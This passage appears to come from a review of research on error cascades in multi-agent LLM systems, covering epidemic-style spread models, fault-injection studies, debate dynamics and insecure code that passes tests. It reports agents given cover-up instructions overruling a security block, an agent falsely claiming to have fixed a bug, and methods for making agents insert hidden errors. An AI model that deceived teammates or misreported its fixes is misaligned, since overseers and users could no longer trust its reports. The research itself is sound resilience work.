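Shekkizhar and colleagues call this "detection without consequence". The example shows that a lead agent can overrule a correct objection unless the system gives the objection some force. It does not show how often an honest lead would do so, because this lead had private instructions to cover up the truth. In another scenario, a security agent marked a software release "block", but the release agent, which also had cover-up instructions, marked it "ship". Nothing in the system made the release wait for security clearance.

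Detection can also fail to help when no agent is hiding anything. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, including some from Magentic-One, a system whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of the team's progress. In 41% of the Magentic-One runs, some component noticed a problem, mainly because the ledger flagged loops, but the response was ineffective. Across all 95 runs, the first symptom appeared a median of five recorded hops after the original error, so an orchestrator that detects only the loop may restart work from a point several steps past the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which a warning saved the task.

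Researchers who measure cascades can also mistake objections for errors. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), agents planned trips while one of them had weather data for the wrong month. An automated judge counted reports of a teammate's error as hallucinations. This kind of scoring can make a team look worse because its agents catch errors.

### Defects behind passing tests

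Unlike the heat-pump analyst, coding agents can check their work by running tests, but passing a test can make a faulty result seem more reliable than it is. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks that required writing secure code or repairing a known weakness. Among 1,030 valid runs, they confirmed 170 in which the code passed the available tests but had a security flaw.

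In one task, an agent had to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The program passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

Another flaw began with a planner that divided a file-reading task into steps but left out the requirement to keep users inside a permitted folder. The engineer agent implemented the plan as written. The reviewer checked the program against the same plan, which didn't include the requirement, and approved it.

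Of the 170 flaws, 115 came from multi-agent frameworks. Of these, 87 first appeared in the work of a planner or architect and then got past both the engineer and the reviewer. Bai and colleagues report that reviewers rarely flagged the flaws, but this is partly because all 170 were found in finished code, which would not contain flaws that a reviewer had caught and an engineer had fixed.

The 170 cases also don't give a general failure rate, because the researchers selected tasks to find a variety of flaws. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably write safer code. But a better model would not make the tests more thorough, and a program that fails on dangerous inputs will still pass if the tests contain only harmless ones.

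### Errors that announce themselves and errors that look valid

Agents and the software around them repaired obvious errors, such as a failed tool call, far more often than errors that looked like valid input, such as a wrong number in the right format. The experiments with damaged messages fit this pattern. Incomplete evidence caused many silent failures, unlike evidence that never arrived, which caused none.

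Agents don't always repair even visible errors. In the loan scenario, the success rate after tool failures was 70%. An ambiguous instruction falls somewhere in between, because an agent can see that the wording is unclear but may guess what it means instead of asking.

Whether an error looks valid also depends on what the receiving agent can see. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) puts a similar idea in its title, that recovery depends on whether a later stage can work out the right value again. The model still had the numbers it needed when the calculator failed in the arithmetic chain, but it had only the corrupted value when the context was polluted.

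The same error can therefore become harder to catch as it moves along a chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies pipelines in which a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer each receive only the previous agent's text. The share of invented claims that no later check could recover rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last. A check at the end reduced the share of surviving errors only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%, because earlier agents had already rewritten the details it needed.

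In the heat-pump example, the analyst might still have found a fall of one third surprising enough to investigate. Telling the writer to be more careful would have achieved little, because it had only the percentage. The writer would have needed the original sales table and a clear instruction to check the percentage against it.

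## Can the spread of one error be predicted mathematically?

Epidemiologists use equations to estimate whether an infection will spread, based on how easily it passes between people, how quickly they recover and who meets whom. Several groups have adapted these equations to teams of agents, replacing the infection with a false claim. If the equations work, engineers could compare designs before building them. *From Spark to Fire* derives such a model, fits it to small teams and tracks a planted false claim through six agent frameworks.

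### Deriving the threshold

The model describes how one false claim spreads through a team that exchanges messages in rounds. For each agent i, sᵢ(t) is the probability that the agent has adopted the claim at round t. Two numbers determine how sᵢ(t) changes. The transmission probability β is the chance per round that a given reader adopts the claim from an agent that has already adopted it. The recovery rate δ is the chance per round that an agent drops the claim through checking, correction or forgetting.

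Suppose agent i reads the output of agent j. The claim passes from j to i only if j has adopted it (probability sⱼ) and i then takes it over (probability β), so the attempt fails with probability 1 − βsⱼ. If i reads several agents and their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is one minus that product. The full update is:

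sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first part covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that newly adopts it. For example, suppose β is 0.4, δ is 0.1, and an agent with a 50% chance of having adopted the claim reads two agents that have certainly adopted it. The chance of new adoption is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the agent's probability rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.77.

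When an error has just appeared, all the probabilities are small, so the chance of new adoption is roughly β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. In a full mesh of five agents that all have the same small probability s, each agent reads four others, so its next probability is about (1 − δ)s + 4βs. This is larger than s if 4β is greater than δ.

For other topologies, the 4 is replaced by the spectral radius ρ(A) of the adjacency matrix A, a table that records which agents read which others. In general, the error grows early on if βρ(A) > δ. This condition has the same form as a classic result on epidemics in networks, which *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) credits to Chakrabarti and colleagues.

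### The spectral radius of five agents

*Epidemics models in Networks* (Pereira, 2025) explains the spectral radius as the rate at which the number of possible routes through a network grows as the routes get longer. A route may visit the same agent more than once.

In a full mesh of five agents, a message can go from any agent to four others, so each extra step multiplies the number of routes by four and ρ is 4. In a two-way star of five, a message at the hub can go to any of four workers, but a message at a worker can only return to the hub. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of routes by four, equivalent to doubling it at each step, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain of five, no route is longer than four steps, so ρ is 0.

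*Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves that the same holds for every network without loops. If a network has loops, ρ is 1 when none of them overlap and greater than 1 when some do. Adding a single reply link to the chain, so that the third agent can write back to the second, raises ρ from 0 to 1.

### A threshold that a chain never crosses

With ρ at zero, βρ(A) is also zero and can never exceed δ, however readily agents adopt what they read. By this test, an error in a one-way chain should never take off. The fitted values in *From Spark to Fire* show how misleading that can be:

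| Topology | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Above threshold? | Final share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | Yes | 100% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | Yes | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | No | 92% |

The appendix confirms that each agent in the chain linked only to the next. The chain also had the highest transmission probability of the three. If an error crosses each of four handoffs with probability 0.92, it reaches the last agent 0.92⁴, or 72%, of the time. On average, it corrupts 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴, or about 3.3, of the four later agents. This sum directly estimates the cascade radius and, for a chain, is far more useful than the threshold.

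The threshold fails here because it tests whether an error can persist indefinitely, which requires a loop. Drysdale and Johnson (2024), in *The Connection between Non-normality and Trophic Coherence in Directed Graphs*, explain that in a layered network with few loops, a rumour or epidemic may reach most of the network and then disappear. A pipeline delivers its answer as soon as the last agent finishes, so an error can affect that answer even if it would not persist.

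The threshold can also overestimate how far an error will spread. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* considers a ring in which each infected member can infect its two neighbours and then recovers for good. Because the infection can only pass from one neighbour to the next, the expected size of the outbreak stays the same however large the ring is, even when the threshold predicts a large outbreak. Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, add that in networks with one-way links, the classic formula gives only a lower bound on the true threshold.

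Reply links raise ρ in the formula, and therefore the risk, because a false claim can travel back along them. But a correction can use the same link, as in Table-Critic's revision loop. The model can include this benefit only through a higher δ, which someone has to measure.

### How well do the fitted values hold up?

To estimate β and δ, the researchers gave one agent a meaningless random codeword and counted it as adopted by another agent if that agent's output contained the exact codeword. They used five agents, five rounds and 20 trials for each topology. The fitted curves were usually within about three to seven percentage points of the observed ones.

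This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers fitted two parameters to only four points on each curve. They also started every agent in the model at the average adoption level from the first round, rather than starting the codeword at one agent, so the fits don't test whether the model can predict how an error spreads from a particular agent. A meaningless codeword also gives agents nothing to check or dispute, which may be why the fitted recovery rates (δ) were so close to zero. With δ that low, almost any network with a loop is above the threshold.

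When the researchers fitted the same equations to logs of deliberate attacks, the typical gap grew to about 17 percentage points. The transmission probability, β, also differed between frameworks with the same topology. For the two star frameworks, it was 0.22 in CrewAI and 0.47 in LangGraph. For the two chain frameworks, it was 0.985 in LangChain and 0.593 in MetaGPT. An engineer therefore can't look up β for a topology and apply it to a new system.

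Knowing that a system is above the threshold is also not enough to predict how far an error will spread in a short run. The researchers estimated β and δ for LangGraph and AutoGen, each without protection and with two settings of a defence that screens messages. All six cases were above the threshold, but the final share of agents that adopted the error ranged from 4% to 80%. In the 4% case, early growth in the model was only about 7% per round, so an error would need roughly ten rounds to double. The researchers call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

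Other models of this kind have similar problems. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses the spectral radius to separate errors that fade from errors that grow, but its matrix contains the strength of each agent's influence instead of just the links. *Contagion Networks* (2026) sets each agent's influence on itself to 1. Any positive influence between agents in a fully connected team then raises ρ above 1, so the model always predicts some amplification in such a team.

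### A false notice in six frameworks

One experiment in *From Spark to Fire* used a more realistic falsehood, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers introduced it at the first agent in teams of three or four and recorded which agents relied on it. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2% of agents had done so in the sixth, LangChain.

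The topology affected how the notice spread. In LangChain and MetaGPT, it moved along the chain one agent at a time. In the two star topologies, LangGraph and CrewAI, it went straight to the workers once the hub had adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where all agents read a shared conversation, it reached every agent within three messages. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these did not reliably stop the notice.

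However, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, the standing directions that define its job, which an agent has good reason to trust. The experiment is therefore more like someone setting up a team with outdated information than like an agent making a mistake.

False claims spread much less often when they arrived as ordinary messages. The researchers inserted one into each of the six frameworks on three kinds of task, with 60 runs per combination. The claim usually reached the final product in few runs or none. All the reported rates were below 12% except for MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, at 46.7%. Claims that the researchers deliberately made more persuasive reached it far more often. The transmission probability therefore depends heavily on where a claim appears and how credible it looks, as well as on the network.

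The notice experiment counted agents and the message experiment counted final products, so the two measures differ slightly. Even so, the near-total spread of the notice is not a good estimate of how far a typical mistake, such as the wrong heat-pump figure, will spread.

### Starting at the hub or at a worker

In the two star frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, the researchers also compared a notice planted at the hub with one planted at a worker. The notice reached 100% of agents in both frameworks when planted at the hub, but 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when planted at a worker.

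An error at the hub is clearly more dangerous, but the low figures for workers don't prove that the hub blocked the error. These teams had four agents, so if the seeded worker alone had adopted the notice in every run, the figure would have been 25%. The worker must often have not used the notice in its own output, or LangGraph's supervisor may not have called on that worker.

The size of the difference is also hard to explain with the model. In a star of four agents, the linear version predicts that an error at the hub grows about 1.7 times as strongly as one at a worker, but the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. A likely reason is that the model uses the same β for every link, whereas a worker probably follows a manager's instruction more readily than a manager accepts a worker's comment.

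### Do errors become harder to remove?

*From Spark to Fire* also reports "consensus inertia", meaning that a team resists correction more strongly the longer it has worked with an error. The idea is plausible, because later agents build code, plans and calculations on the false premise. As evidence, the researchers intervened at different points and counted the polluted rounds:

| Step at which they intervened | Agent they corrected | Polluted rounds before the intervention |
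|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

This measure grows with delay almost by definition. If every round before the intervention were polluted, the count would be about 1, 3 and 5. The numbers show that errors accumulate while nobody corrects them, but resistance to correction would have to be measured in the rounds after the correction. A better test would plant the same error, correct the same agent at different times and count how many more rounds the team needed to recover.

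Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested resistance more directly. They simulated 30 agents that repeatedly decided whether to accept a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, based on how many of their neighbours accepted it. They gradually increased the number of permanent believers, who could never change their answer, and then reduced it to zero. It took many permanent believers to create a consensus, but the consensus remained after all of them had gone. The gap between the number needed to create a consensus and the number needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible forecasts.

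This is evidence of lock-in, though from an artificial setting. The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, is very small, and with another small model, Mistral 7B, the gap vanished for the most plausible forecast. The agents also had no weather data, so they could not discover that the consensus was wrong.

### Does each additional believer count for less?

The product formula assumes that each neighbour with the error has a separate chance of passing it on. If β is 0.4, one such neighbour gives a 40% chance of adoption, a second adds 24 points and a third adds about 14. The first always has the largest effect.

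Banerjee and Moghaddas found a different, S-shaped pattern when they told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast and measured the probability that it would accept the forecast too. A few accepting peers had little effect, but as more accepted, the probability rose steeply. For a plausible forecast, it took three expert peers to bring the probability to 50%, but more than nine if the peers were described as unreliable. Some agents, whose instructions made them highly sceptical, never accepted it.

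An S-shaped curve makes the early-growth calculation unreliable. A test with one believer might suggest that β is close to zero and the team is safe, even though three believers together could spread the error through it. The arrangement of links then matters in ways ρ does not capture. In the 30-agent simulation, a borderline-plausible forecast reached 67% of agents in tightly clustered networks and 43% in random networks with the same average number of links. The random networks had a spectral radius at least as large, so they would have looked at least as risky under the threshold.

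### More links, or the same messages shared out?

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) presents a more detailed model in which an agent can receive a claim without adopting it, and can later correct it. In this model, denser networks spread errors more easily if every new link carries as much traffic as the old ones, but density does not change the threshold for spread if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients. A group chat, where everyone reads every message in full, is closer to the first case.

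Links also help by letting agents compare answers. In an illustrative calculation with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With the researchers' assumed values for traffic per link, some networks can meet that target and still keep errors below the threshold if a third of the agents exposed to an error adopt it, but none can if two-thirds do.

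Niu and colleagues then tested teams of six grok-4.3 agents on 36 made-up tasks. The agent that started the error passed it to an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours and 1.67 when it had five. In both cases, one third of exposed neighbours adopted the error. But the prompts listed a reliability score for each source, and the model always followed the source with the higher score. The share was one third because two of the six agents had a lower score than the false report. The test confirms that more exposure means more adoptions when nothing else changes, but it does not estimate how readily agents believe one another.

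### Adding up effects along each path

Yu and colleagues calculate how an error spreads without using the threshold. They measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, multiply these responses along each path through the workflow, and add the results. If agents take turns for three rounds, each turn counts as a separate step, so the calculation has no endless loops and also works for chains.

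The method was good at ranking the experimental conditions by how much errors changed the final answer. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement averaged about 0.84 for three Qwen models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Across ten sets of questions, it varied from 0.50 to 0.93. A regression that predicted the final output directly from the initial error had a rank correlation of 0.47. The method was much less accurate at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression.

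The predictions also require a lot of preparation. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent, and another language model has to score the differences between runs. They checked that model's reliability, but with a different scoring procedure from the one used for the predictions. Their mathematical model is still the most promising of these for finding which of several workflows is most sensitive to errors, but it does not give the probability that a particular run will fail.

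### A simpler calculation for parallel workers

The mathematics is much easier when agents work in parallel without reading one another's output. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) considers n workers that each do a separate subtask and err with probability p. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the combined result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

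If three workers each err independently 10% of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 27.1%, or 2.71 times the rate of one worker. This amplification factor can't exceed the number of workers, n, because the chance that at least one errs is at most the sum of their individual chances. It also can't exceed 1/p, where p is the error rate of one worker, because a probability can't exceed 100%. With twenty such workers, the chance that at least one errs is 88%, a factor of 8.8.

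A hub that catches a share d of errors lowers each worker's effective error rate to p(1 − d) and the upper limit on amplification to n(1 − d). If the hub catches half of the three workers' errors, the team fails 14.3% of the time, an amplification factor of 1.43.

The word "amplification" can mislead here, because Banu compares a team that does n subtasks with an agent that does only one. A single agent that did all three subtasks with the same error rate would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the factor reflects the size of the job, not the spread of an error. Banu also warns against treating amplification factors measured on real benchmarks as estimates of n or d.

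The calculation changes if the workers share a cause of error. Suppose all three rely on the same sales database, and it is wrong 10% of the time. If they make no other errors, the team fails in 10% of runs instead of 27.1%. But when the database is wrong, all three results are wrong and consistent with one another, so a hub that looks for disagreements would catch none of these errors.

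## Does adding agents amplify errors or damp them?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central orchestrator amplify them 4.4 times. These widely quoted figures are easily mistaken for multiples of the failure rate. The success rates from the same experiments show a much smaller effect.

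### Four kinds of team

The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. The tasks include financial analysis, office work, web research, software repair, work on a command line, and crafting objects in a Minecraft environment. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four designs:

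- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also send one another some messages.

Every design had the same tools, the same task prompts and about the same total number of tokens, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens to reason with than the single agent did.

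People who quote the 17.2 figure seldom mention that the independent teams' aggregator only joined the agents' outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote. If two agents had reported sales of 80,000 heat pumps and the third 40,000, it would have passed on all three figures. Kim and colleagues designed it this way to separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of correcting errors. Their result therefore does not apply to agents that work separately and then vote.

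### What the 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The trace-level factor uses the tokens in the logs to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The well-known figures are trace-level factors: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized.

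The factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

It is unclear what the trace-level factor measures. It is meant to reflect coordination failures, but Kim and colleagues counted none in the independent teams, whose agents did not coordinate. Those teams also took only 58% more turns than a single agent, the smallest increase of any team design. The researchers used a single value for each design across all models and task sets, so the factor can't show whether errors spread further in some kinds of work than in others.

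The researchers also tested whether the factor helped predict success. On its own, it had no detectable effect (p = 0.658), and they concluded that efficiency and overhead better explained the differences between designs. A related term was significant, with higher-factor designs doing relatively worse where the single agent was already good (p = 0.022). That result remained significant when they allowed for similarities within each task set (p = 0.030), but not when they corrected for testing 19 terms at once. Overhead and efficiency also have one fixed value per design, so the regression has only five designs with which to separate these influences.

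### Failure rates, task by task

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their table of average success rates gives a lower range:

| Design | Success rate | Failure rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 52.3% | 0.98 |
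| Hybrid | 45.2% | 54.8% | 1.03 |

Only the independent teams failed noticeably more often than a single agent. Most of these success rates match the averages of the four task sets in the original study, though the table is labelled as covering all six. The conclusion is the same with all six, where the ratios are about 1.14 for independent teams, 1.03 for centralized and 0.99 for decentralized.

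The averages combine tasks with very different results. The next table gives the same ratio for each task set, calculated from the published success rates. A value below 1 means the team failed less often than the single agent.

| Tasks | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Office work | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Web research | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
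| Software repair | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Command line | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Minecraft crafting | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.55 |

The kind of task mattered more than the design of the team. Every design did better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings, but worse at crafting. In one example, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

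That team wasted its budget rather than spreading an error. Nobody planted errors in these experiments, so the task-level factor combines the effect of cascades with every other way teamwork helps or hurts. The software and command-line results are also imprecise, because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind.

The study's most robust finding is that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse. The number of agents had no clear effect of its own. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents with two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, while a debating team of the stronger model did best with fewer.

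Even independent teams did not always do worse than a single agent. In a later test on web research, they scored lower with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%) but slightly higher with Gemini 3 Pro (40% against 36%).

### The errors that teams caught

Kim and colleagues also measured how many factual errors each design removed, which they call error absorption. Designs in which agents check one another had 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are relatively easy to verify. Independent teams had 4.6% more. The reduction was not the same for every kind of error:

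| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Calculation errors build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| An agent omits earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Agents fail to coordinate | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Errors of omission, the kind that spoiled the heat-pump figure, fell the most. Kim and colleagues credit the orchestrator, which sees every subagent's output and can restore what one of them left out. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication pattern, had the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%, and their calculation errors rose to 26.4%.

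Centralized teams made fewer factual errors but failed about as many tasks, likely because a team that makes fewer errors can still run out of budget before it finishes. These figures suggest that checking damps errors, but testing this directly requires planting an error and measuring the damage.

### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, simulating a faulty agent in two ways. With AutoTransform, a language model rewrites the agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but adds errors that are hard to spot. With AutoInject, the agent keeps its normal instructions, and a program intercepts its messages and replaces some lines or sentences with wrong ones. By default, the program altered a fifth of the lines in every message.

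AutoInject controls the error rate much better than prompting does. When the researchers told a GPT-3.5 agent to put errors in 40% of its lines of code, it put them in about 9% on average, and individual results ranged from none to 90%.

The six systems had three kinds of structure. In linear systems, such as MetaGPT, each agent passes its work to the next. In flat systems, such as Camel, agents discuss the work with one another. In hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent receives work from several others, as in MAD, where two agents debate and a judge decides. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. All the systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with one faulty agent at a time.

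| Structure | Normal score | Score with a faulty agent | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 39% |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 | 9% |

The losses of 5.5, 10.5 and 23.7 are points on a scale from 0 to 100, though they are often quoted as percentages. As a share of the original score, they are considerably larger.

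Huang and colleagues also made a single GPT-3.5 agent faulty. Its score fell from 48.0 to 21.7 with AutoTransform and to 31.7 with AutoInject. GPT-3.5 teams with one faulty member scored between 38.2 and 48.1, so the healthy agents limited the damage. But of these teams, only the hierarchical ones under AutoInject did as well as one healthy agent working alone. With GPT-4o, hierarchical teams with a faulty member scored 60.8 and 64.0, while a healthy single agent scored 60.5.

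### Is it really the hierarchy?

Huang and colleagues attribute the small loss to the agent at the top, which receives several answers to the same subtask. When one is wrong, the others make the error easier to notice.

Their results for individual systems support this explanation better than they support a general benefit from hierarchy. In programming with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, MAD lost 8.5 points. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, lost 23.2 points, the same as the linear MetaGPT, although AgentVerse started from a higher score. Each structure was represented by only two systems, so anything else that sets MAD apart also affects the average for hierarchies.

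A separate test used simpler teams of four. On the arithmetic questions, a star with one leader fell from 36 points to 30 with AutoTransform and 28 with AutoInject, while a mesh fell from 28 to 20 and 16, respectively. There were only 50 questions, so the star lost just one fewer question than the mesh with AutoTransform and two fewer with AutoInject. With Llama 3.1 70B, hierarchical systems again lost the least under AutoInject (20.5 points), but this time flat systems lost more than linear ones (40.2 against 35.1).

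The main experiment also favored hierarchies because the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, never the judge or the planner. When Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to make AgentVerse's solver faulty, the system scored 16 on the arithmetic questions. Adding a faulty critic lowered the score to 14, but adding a faulty planner lowered it to 2. In *From Spark to Fire*, too, an error planted at the hub of a star network spread much further than one planted at a worker. The 5.5 points therefore apply to a hierarchy whose leader is not faulty.

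### Errors that helped

Semantic errors, which let the code run but make it do the wrong thing, did more damage than syntax errors. Across the six systems, AutoInject lowered the average programming score from 64.7 to 47.8 when it inserted syntax errors and to 39.2 when it inserted semantic errors. The difference was greatest in Self-collaboration, a linear system that uses a compiler to check whether the code runs. It scored 75.6 with syntax errors, almost the same as without injected errors, and 40.9 with semantic errors.

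Agents also relied too much on what others wrote about the code. In one example, an agent pointed out a bug. A second agent returned the code unchanged with a comment saying it had corrected the bug, and the first agent replied that the code looked good.

Planted errors occasionally improved the result. In Camel, the assistant made a mistake in a program for calculating Fibonacci numbers, and its partner missed it. AutoInject then added a second mistake beside the first. The partner pointed out the new one, and the assistant corrected both. In MAD, planted errors raised the score for judging chatbot answers by up to 12.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the errors stopped the debaters from repeating themselves.

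Asking agents to look for errors worked better than either structure alone. The researchers told every agent in Self-collaboration to challenge what it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. AutoTransform had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0. The paper's claim of recovering up to 96.4% of the loss comes from this best case.

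### When agents change each other's minds

A judge in MAD compares answers without having to defend one of its own. In many debates, though, each agent answers first and then revises its answer after reading the others', so it can drop a correct answer as well as a wrong one. If two agents disagree and one is right, the exchange helps on average only if the wrong agent switches answers more often than the right one does.

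Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, counted both kinds of change. They had three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer questions separately and saved the answers. Then they let each copy revise its answer after a message from one of the others, or after no message at all. For medical exam questions on which the sender and receiver began with one right answer between them, the results were:

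| What the receiver saw | Wrong answers corrected (of 116) | Correct answers abandoned (of 116) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message, only a second try | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| The sender's answer | 45 | 23 | 22 |
| The sender's full reasoning | 93 | 67 | 26 |

Including its reasoning made the sender more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. This more than doubled the number of corrections but nearly tripled the number of correct answers abandoned. The net gain was 26 with the reasoning and 22 with the answer alone, a difference too small to show that sending the reasoning was better.

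Telling the receiver to check each outside claim against the question, and then its own reasoning, made it less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When given the sender's full reasoning, it now corrected 66 wrong answers and abandoned 38 correct ones, for a net gain of 28. There is little sign that it got better at telling good reasoning from bad.

When both agents started with a wrong answer, an agent that saw the other's reasoning reached the right answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 2.5% when it simply tried again. Across all 720 revisions, including these, Li and colleagues found that seeing the reasoning produced 86 correct answers that a second try without a message would have missed, but lost 75 that the second try would have got right. The net gain was therefore only 11 correct answers, although the agents often changed their answers.

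### Other counts of corrected and abandoned answers

Debate can also lower accuracy overall. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which proposes a new debate method, reports results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Standard debate changed 14.9% of all answers from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 73%. Self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer wins, changed 1.8% from right to wrong and 3.9% from wrong to right. The new method did better than both, but its developers had an interest in that result and may not have tuned standard debate as carefully as their own method.

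The outcome also depends on which agent reads the other's reasoning. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, had two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, read each other's reasoning. On 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 initially got 60% right and Gemma-2 got 88%. After reading Gemma-2's reasoning, Phi-3 corrected 20 answers and abandoned only one correct one. On 98 networking questions, where Gemma-2 was again the stronger model, it corrected five answers after reading Phi-3's reasoning but abandoned six correct ones. The weaker agent has more to gain because it starts with more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose.

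Debate is least useful when the agents share the source of their error and none has another source, because all their arguments start from the same misleading evidence. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna and two smaller models the same evidence, including a sentence chosen to mislead Luna. The models voted, read one another's answers and reasons, and voted again. Of 232 teams that were right in the first vote, 55 were wrong in the second, while only 11 of the 232 that started wrong recovered. The researchers picked equal numbers of right and wrong teams, so these counts don't show how often such errors occur, but they do show that discussion gave little protection against evidence that misled the whole team.

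A majority can also be wrong without any shared evidence. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (2026) describes a question on which only one of three agents began with the right answer. Under one existing method, that agent switched to the majority's wrong answer. Under the paper's own method, which tracks which answers support or contradict each other, one of the other two switched to the right answer instead. The paper also reports that cross-examination sometimes made agents abandon correct answers, so its method has not removed the risk.

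### Why hierarchies do best in one study and badly in another

Hierarchical systems lost the least in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but in *When Messages Go Wrong* they did far worse than the workflow called Flat. The two results look contradictory mainly because the same words describe different designs:

- In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, an agent at the top can compare several answers to the same subtask. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a supervisor receives evidence from a single worker by a single route, so it has nothing to compare.
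- Huang and colleagues' flat systems are discussions among peers. The Flat workflow is a chain with a spare link for the worker's evidence.

Kim and colleagues use "centralized" in yet another sense, to describe a system in which an orchestrator can divide a task among three subagents. The orchestrator may check their work, but if each subagent has a different subtask, it does not get three answers to the same question.

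The two studies also tested different faults. Huang and colleagues made an agent produce wrong content that arrived on time and looked normal. To catch it, a team needs another version of the answer and an agent that compares the two. Many of the faults in *When Messages Go Wrong* made content disappear. A spare route solves that problem because the decision agent can use whichever copy arrives, without judging its content.

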